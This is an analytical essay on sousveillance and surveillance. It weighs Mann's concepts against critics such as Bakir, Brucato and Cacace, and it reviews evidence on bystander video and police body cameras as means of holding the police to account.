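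The test also leaves open what a balance would be. Mann and Ferenbok describe "McVeillance" as the ratio of surveillance to sousveillance, which one can write as M = S/s. Equiveillance would presumably mean M = 1, and a shop that banned its customers' cameras would push s toward zero and M toward infinity. Any value in between requires a unit for measuring both sides. Participants in the seminar series behind Bakir's article raised this problem in DATA-PSST's *In a Veillance Society, can we resist dataveillance of our selves?* when they asked how many sousveillant cameras equal one surveillant camera. If Bakir is right, even a good unit would not be enough, because a citizen's recording that an agency can search adds the same amount to both S and s. If S is 10 and s is 2, a recording that adds 1 to each lowers the ratio from 5 to about 3.7, which is closer to balance even though surveillance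 has grown and still exceeds sousveillance by 8.

### Who keeps the recordings

Companies can profit from people's recordings whether or not an agency ever searches them. In 2020 Glencora Borradaile and Joshua Reeves named the commercial version of the criticism "sousveillance capitalism", a play on "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for businesses that make money from data about people's behavior.

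Doorbell cameras are a practical test of whether sousveillance feeds surveillance. In 2003 Mann and colleagues counted citizens photographing police officers at their doors as sousveillance, and doorbell cameras at many American homes now do this automatically. The Avery Review, an architecture journal, put the number of active Ring doorbells in the United States at about ten million in 2023 and called Amazon's network a "distributed panopticon" tied to the company's private cloud. By 2026 a Ring doorbell could combine 4K video with sound detection and facial recognition. The householder decides where to put the camera but has little way to see how Amazon's system interprets the footage.

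Nguyen and Zelickson (2022), in *At the Digital Doorstep*, pointed out that a customer's porch is also a delivery driver's workplace, where customers now supervise the driver by camera. Residents can therefore use the same doorbell camera for sousveillance of police officers and surveillance of delivery drivers. Benjamin (2024), in *Squeeveillance*, examined *Ring Nation*, a television show that uses doorbell footage as entertainment, and argued that cute doorbell videos help make surveillance seem normal.

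The commercial criticism is better supported here than Bakir's account of the state, because sending footage to Amazon's cloud is part of how the product works. But if an officer misbehaves on the porch, the householder still has video evidence, even though Amazon also gains from the footage.

Camera glasses are closer to the EyeTap, and how far the criticism applies to them also depends on where the footage goes. If it stays on a device the wearer controls, the manufacturer gets nothing. If the glasses send it to the manufacturer for storage or analysis, the company gains a recording even when the wearer is filming a guard who has told her to stop. Mann could leave this problem out of his early account because he designed his own apparatus, but someone who buys a finished product usually can't ignore it.

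### Mann's side

Mann had described ways to interrupt this flow before Bakir published her criticism. In 2013 he distinguished "univeillance", which blocks surveillance but allows sousveillance, from "counterveillance", which blocks both. Bakir adopted both terms. Her extreme example of counterveillance was Osama bin Laden, who hid without using any networked communications. Her examples of univeillance were anonymization and end-to-end encryption, which let people keep communicating and recording.

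DATA-PSST explained univeillance differently, as "one-party consent", in which one person records another who has not agreed to it. One-party consent laws for telephone calls combine the two meanings, since they allow a participant, but not an eavesdropper, to record a call. End-to-end encryption enforces a similar rule, because the people in a conversation can keep a copy that the company carrying it cannot read.

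These ideas address only part of Bakir's problem, and they were not a reply to her. Encryption can protect the clerk's photograph on its way to the reporter, but it does not necessarily hide that she contacted him, which is what an investigator most wants to know. It also does not help a witness who posts a video publicly, because the police can watch it too.

In 2005, Mann defined sousveillance as the human-centered "capture, processing, storage, recall, and transmission of sensory information". DATA-PSST took this to require that people control their data at every stage, and asked when a selfie uploaded to the cloud stops being sousveillance. If it stops at upload, sousveillance cannot feed a company's database, because nothing in the database counts as sousveillance. But this would also exclude much of the everyday phone recording that Mann and Ferenbok had placed their hopes in. The definition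 is more useful as a design goal for cameras whose owners control the recordings throughout.

Mann gave a keynote in the seminar series, whose contributions Bakir credited with helping her conceive her article. One question it raised was whether his vocabulary, which grew out of the panopticon and mostly concerned cameras, could apply to data at all. He had already gone beyond cameras to some extent. Danaher noted in an essay for the IEET that Ali and Mann did not restrict "watching" to sight. In 2016, a year after Bakir's article, Mann wrote that surveillance includes data surveillance and that a machine learning algorithm conducts surveillance when it senses people. He wanted people to be able to sense such machines in return. This partly answers the complaint that he thought only of guards and towers, but it does not address the combining of records, since people who fully understand their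 own phones may still not know which databases a company has linked to their names.

Bakir, Feilzer and McStay (2017), who edited a special theme of the journal *Big Data & Society*, conceded in *Introducing Veillance and Transparency* that balanced mutual watching "may be unrealisable in practice". Some contributors were harsher. Dan McQuillan dismissed veillance as the wrong metaphor for how algorithms see. Peter Mantello coined "ikeaveillance" for do-it-yourself surveillance by volunteers, which he thought contributed to crime-prediction systems. His argument is close to Bakir's, except that his participants mean to help. Rexhepi (2016), in *Liberal luxury*, turned from liberal democracies to places on the periphery. There the question was whether sousveillance could disrupt violence such as drone strikes on people identified from their metadata, which is much harder than embarrassing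 a shop manager.

Mann's contribution to the theme concerned big data and "little data". As Bakir and colleagues summarized it, he called for bottom-up transparency in computer engineering and argued that scientists have the right and responsibility to understand their instruments. He also held that veillance matters between people and computers as well as among people. Such transparency would let a phone's owner find out what the device records and where it sends the data, which would help her avoid unknowingly giving data to a company. It would not give her control over copies already on the company's servers or prevent an agency from searching them.

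## Does filming the police hold them to account?

In March 1991, George Holliday filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. He used a Sony Handycam from his apartment and gave the tape to a local television station. The tape is the best-known example in Mann and colleagues' 2003 paper, and it is a good test of whether filming the police holds them to account, meaning that someone with authority investigates what they did and can punish them for it.

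Prosecutors used the tape at the trial of four officers, and the jury convicted none of them. Five nights of rioting followed, in which about 50 people died. At a second trial in 1993, a federal jury convicted two of the officers of violating King's civil rights.

The tape had its clearest effect before either trial. An independent commission under the lawyer Warren Christopher investigated the department and wrote that it owed its existence to Holliday's video. Brucato (2015), in *The New Transparency*, quotes the commission's reasons. King's brother had tried to file a complaint and got nowhere, and the officers had falsified their report. The commission, which had also reviewed how the department handled 700 other complaints, concluded that without the tape an investigation might well have ended in a finding of "not sustained", because the officers contradicted King and his two passengers,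 and the department did not usually treat passengers as independent witnesses.

Police can also respond to a video by casting doubt on it. In September 2011, during the Occupy Wall Street protests in New York, a video of Officer Anthony Bologna macing protesters spread online, and a police spokesman implied that it had been selectively edited. The protesters could show the incident from other angles because several people had filmed it. David Banks, writing that November on the blog Cyborgology, compared this to scientists replicating an experiment. A single video can mislead viewers by where it starts and stops, but this is much harder when several other people have filmed the same events.

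Banks was hopeful about what he called the "Panopticon in the Crowds", but he saw that the crowd lacked a guard's ability to respond. A prison guard who spots a knife has a set procedure to follow. Protesters who film police brutality can call for a dismissal or criminal charges, but then have to wait for someone with authority to act.

### What viewers saw in Bristol

Extra camera angles help show that a video is genuine, but viewers may still disagree about whether the police did anything wrong. On 21 April 2011, police raided a squat in the Stokes Croft district of Bristol, England, and violent clashes broke out between officers and the public. The press linked the violence to a local campaign against a new Tesco supermarket. Residents blamed heavy-handed policing, and YouTube videos seemed to support them. One showed an officer shoving a man out of the way without warning.

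In *Every little helps?*, Reilly (2015) analyzed the themes in viewers' comments on such videos. Some commenters could not understand the police tactics, and some said the police had brutalized them during the events. But most did not see police brutality in the footage, according to Reilly's summary of the results in a 2020 encyclopedia entry. Commenters criticized the crowd's behavior more than they criticized the riot police, and often complained that officers had been too gentle with onlookers. Many also treated the violence as part of the Tesco campaign, as the newspapers had. Reilly concluded that this kind of footage may raise as many questions about the alleged victims as about the police.

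He also thought that news coverage had influenced the commenters. This is plausible, but the comments alone can't establish it, since someone who already disliked squatters might both believe the newspapers and blame the crowd. People who comment on riot videos are also not a representative sample of the public. None of them had to decide whether an officer had broken a rule, as an investigator would after taking statements from both men. The study is therefore better evidence of whether footage persuades the public than of whether it gets an officer disciplined.

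Footage of police violence can also change minds without leading to an indictment. In July 2014 a bystander filmed New York police officers holding Eric Garner in a chokehold while he said "I can't breathe" eleven times. Black Lives Matter activists circulated the video as part of a wider campaign. Reilly cites research on the Twitter debates about such footage, which found that some conservatives acknowledged for the first time that these killings were unjust. A grand jury still declined to indict the officer who had choked Garner.

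### Brucato on visibility and punishment

Ben Brucato's article is largely about cop watching, the deliberate recording of police stops, which American activists organized as a movement in the 1990s. Cop watchers rely on an idea he traces to Jean-Jacques Rousseau and to Bentham, who held that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". In this view, the public can hold officials to account if it can see what they do, and officials who escape punishment anyway will lose their legitimacy.

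One of Brucato's examples resembles what Mann had recommended for years. David Whitt lived in the housing project in Ferguson, Missouri, where a police officer killed Michael Brown in August 2014. After the killing, Whitt founded a group called the Canfield Watchmen, which used crowdfunding to give residents more than a hundred wearable cameras to record police stops.

Pete Eyre, a co-founder of the group Cop Block, told Brucato that if the courts did nothing, people who kept seeing videos of officers who went unpunished would stop calling the police, deferring to them and paying for them.

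Brucato doubts that filming the police restrains officers or gets them punished. Police had killed thousands of Americans in the previous decade, but prosecutors had charged only 54 officers over those deaths. Fewer than a third of the resolved cases ended in conviction, and the average sentence was about three years. Cameras did not reliably restrain officers either. In Hurst, Texas, in 2012, an officer kneed a restrained 17-year-old in the head, marched him past the person filming and shouted his own badge number at the camera without being asked.

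Brucato cites surveys showing that disapproval of the police rises after a publicized beating but soon fades, especially among white Americans. Approval persisted even among white people who thought the police were brutal and racist. He argues that cop watchers imagine a single public that will withdraw its consent all at once. Black residents of segregated neighborhoods, who live with the most policing, had never given much consent. When some of them rebelled in Ferguson and Baltimore, the police used military equipment to put the rebellions down in full view of the cameras.

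His evidence against deterrence is the weakest part of the case. If an officer holds back from hitting someone because a phone is pointed at him, there is no beating to film, so a collection of videos can't show how often cameras prevent violence. The studies he cites to show that police use of force was not declining date from 2000 to 2010, mostly before smartphones were common. The figure of 54 officers also combines filmed and unfilmed killings, and it includes cases in which the officer may have acted lawfully. Measuring the effect of filming would require comparing filmed killings with similar unfilmed ones.

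His argument against the fallback holds up better. The surveys are also old, from 2002 and 2004, but they were conducted after people across the country had watched the King video, which should have shaken public confidence if any video could.

### Cacace on power without images

Kathy Cacace, a media scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, offers an explanation for why videos have so little effect on the police. In *Stop Treating The Protests Like Coachella*, an essay about the 2020 protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, Cacace's key term is "non-optical authority", meaning power that does not come from images. Police officers get this authority from the badge and weapons that the state issues to them. Cacace writes that a bystander's camera can "record the state's bullet, but it cannot deflect it".

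Cacace thinks that a video, at best, persuades some people to vote differently or becomes evidence in a trial whose terms the state sets. The defense can use that evidence too. A recording may show in slow motion that the dead man was unarmed or backing away, but at full speed it can look like confusion and a split-second decision.

She contrasts this with two cases from June 2020 in which she thinks sousveillance worked. In one, an Instagram account published ten videos of influencers posing for photographs at Black Lives Matter protests. Viewers identified one influencer, a model with more than 200,000 followers, and the criticism was so heavy that she made her account private and said her business was ruined. In the other, the Austin police posted a photograph of thank-you notes they had supposedly received. Social media users noticed that the notes were all in the same handwriting and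 had no stamps. The department first credited a kindergarten class, though the city's schools were not in session.

The model's loss mattered because she made her living from her image. The Austin police were embarrassed, but Cacace does not report that they lost any money, officers or powers. Her second example therefore supports her general claim about the police better than it supports her hopes for sousveillance.

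The claim still goes a little too far. Voters elect most American sheriffs and local prosecutors, so public opinion does influence the police, though slowly and indirectly. Evidence in a trial can also matter a great deal, even if the state sets the terms. Minneapolis police first described Floyd's death as a medical incident. A teenage bystander, Darnella Frazier, had filmed it, and in 2021, the year after Cacace's essay, a jury convicted officer Derek Chauvin of murder.

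Convictions like Chauvin's are rare. Cacace reports that American police kill more than 1,000 people a year and that prosecutors had charged only 110 officers since 2005, which is under 1 percent of the deaths. If Brucato's earlier count of 54 used the same definition, prosecutors charged 54 officers in roughly the first ten years and 56 in the next five, so the yearly rate about doubled while phone cameras were spreading. That would weaken the claim that nothing changed, but it is only a hint that filming helped, because the protest movement grew in the same years.

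### Cameras worn by the police

As part of the American government's response to Ferguson, the Justice Department put $20 million into body-worn cameras for police in 2015. Brucato complained that this gave the public more transparency when it had asked for accountability.

A police body camera is hard to classify in Mann's terms. Mann's 2016 classification groups it with other wearable cameras, not with fixed surveillance cameras, because the officer wears it. But it points toward the public, the department sets the rules for when it records and usually controls who sees the footage, and the officer often decides whether to switch it on. If authority is the test, it is a surveillance camera. Cacace places it between surveillance and sousveillance in theory, but says it doesn't work as sousveillance in practice because officers can and do turn it off.

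*Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 116 effects from 30 studies, most of them American, that compared officers who wore cameras with officers who did not. The table gives the average effects for four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average change with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints against officers | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
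| Use of force by officers | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
| Arrests | −3.9% | −12.7% to +5.8% |
| Assaults on officers, or resistance | +15.9% | −4.9% to +41.3% |

Only the fall in complaints is statistically significant, and only barely so. Complaints may have fallen because officers behaved better, or because people became less willing to complain once they knew the police had a recording. For use of force, the data are compatible with both a useful reduction and a small increase. Lum and colleagues add that none of this research directly tested whether cameras make the police more accountable.

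Later reviews have found much the same. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, pooled 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of them about body cameras. Use of force was 11 percent lower and complaints 18 percent lower after the reforms, but neither result was statistically significant, and the averages mix cameras with training programs and other measures. The only significant reduction, 31 percent, came from two studies in which participation was voluntary, and officers who volunteer are probably not the ones cop watchers worry about most.

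In Britain, the College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras* (2021), updated in October 2026, still takes its main findings from Lum and colleagues. It adds a 2023 review of 12 studies, which found that cameras had no significant effect on charges, convictions or guilty pleas. Most of those studies could not establish whether anyone in the criminal case had used the footage.

These studies don't test sousveillance directly. Bystanders could film the officers in the comparison groups with their phones, so the studies measure what a police camera adds when people may already be recording. They provide only weak support for the idea, shared by Mann's supporters and Bentham, that knowing about a camera restrains people. More encouragingly, Lum and colleagues found signs that force falls more where departments leave officers little choice about when to record. If that is right, it matters who controls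 the camera, and officers can't turn a bystander's phone on or off as they can their own cameras.

Officers seem to see body cameras and the public's smartphones as rivals. Lum and colleagues report that many officers like body cameras because the recordings protect them from frivolous complaints and one-sided stories. They also quote other researchers who observe that police footage can counter the public's smartphone recordings.

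Mann argues that both police and citizens should have cameras. In a Forbes article written with a lawyer, he argued that police body cameras are only half the solution to violence between the two groups. Warner Norcross & Judd's *an open carry movement for wearable cameras*, the co-author's summary, explains that giving cameras only to officers creates an imbalance of information and therefore of power. According to the Toronto Observer's *The people's right to record* (2014), Mann and his doctoral student Ryan Janzen took the idea to the Toronto Police Board in October 2014. Their "equivalence principle" would give police, private organizations and civilians equal rights to use recording devices.

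The summary also calls video a proven tool for solving and deterring crime. That claim is too confident about body cameras, but the argument about imbalance doesn't depend on it. A bystander's recording is useful when the department's own recording is missing or the department won't release it.

### McVeillance and the right to record

Mann's case for a right to record draws on his own experience more than on police violence. On July 1, 2012, he says, three McDonald's employees assaulted him because he was wearing his digital eyeglass. That October he coined "McVeillance", after the sociologist George Ritzer's "McDonaldization", for installing surveillance cameras while forbidding people to have or use their own. He pointed out that some stores ban cameras yet put barcodes on watermelons for customers to scan with their phones.

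Mann calculated the ratio of surveillance to sousveillance by counting cameras, so a restaurant with eight cameras and two customers with cameras scores four. The measure works for a restaurant but is less useful for a police stop, because ten officers with body cameras and ten bystanders with phones would score one, a perfect balance, even if the officers could also arrest the bystanders.

In the same essay, Mann argues that surveillance cameras catch pickpockets and shoplifters but leave opportunities for corruption among the police officers and shopkeepers who run them. Adding an oversight committee, he says, only moves the opportunity higher up. He cites a security guard in Edinburgh who used the cameras at a tourist attraction to stalk a cleaner and then sexually assaulted her. The cleaner said that footage that could have proved the assault had gone missing. Mann's remedy is recording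 from below, by people who don't answer to whoever holds the official footage. He concedes that it would be an oversimplification to say that surveillance causes corruption, and he leaves measuring the effect to future research. Still, the Edinburgh case illustrates the danger of letting the people who run the cameras keep the only copy of the footage.

In 2014 Mann argued that banning wearable cameras discriminates against people who depend on them to read small print, translate signs and remember what they have seen. He wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that shops put up cameras to protect five-cent candies and should not forbid people to protect themselves with the same technology. Philipupillai (2014) reported in *Mann argues for right to sousveillance in MIT Technology Review editorial* that Mann considers access to the data from one's own senses a basic human right. Mann also backed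 a proposed New York law, the Mann-Wassell Law, that would have given personal sousveillance the same legal standing as surveillance.

The disability argument is persuasive against a restaurant that throws out a man for wearing a seeing aid, but it gives less support to someone filming an arrest. In 2012 Mann said that a camera for personal use should always count as fair use, and by "personal" he meant not distributing the images to others. A seeing aid that deletes every frame after a second would satisfy that principle. A witness who wants to hold an officer to account has to keep the recording and share it, and she needs a right to do so based on the public's interest in what the police do.

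Such a right would have practical value. Mann noted in 2012 that photographing a police officer in public was legal but that the officer might smash the camera. A commenter on Banks's essay pointed out that Americans were standing trial in 2011 under wiretapping laws for recording the police with their phones. But a report that Brucato cites describes a Connecticut officer who was sentenced to 30 months in prison after arresting a priest for recording.

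Mann's essays of 2012 and 2014 argued against bans on cameras and came before Brucato's and Cacace's criticisms, but they offer part of an answer to Cacace. A right to record is itself a kind of non-optical power, because a court can enforce it against an officer whatever the public thinks of the video. It would protect the person filming, but it would not disarm the officer or change the rules under which a jury judges a shooting. It would also do little about Reilly's finding that most commenters on the Bristol videos sided with the police, since those videos were already on YouTube. And it would not answer Brucato's main objection, which concerns what prosecutors, juries and voters do after they see the recording.
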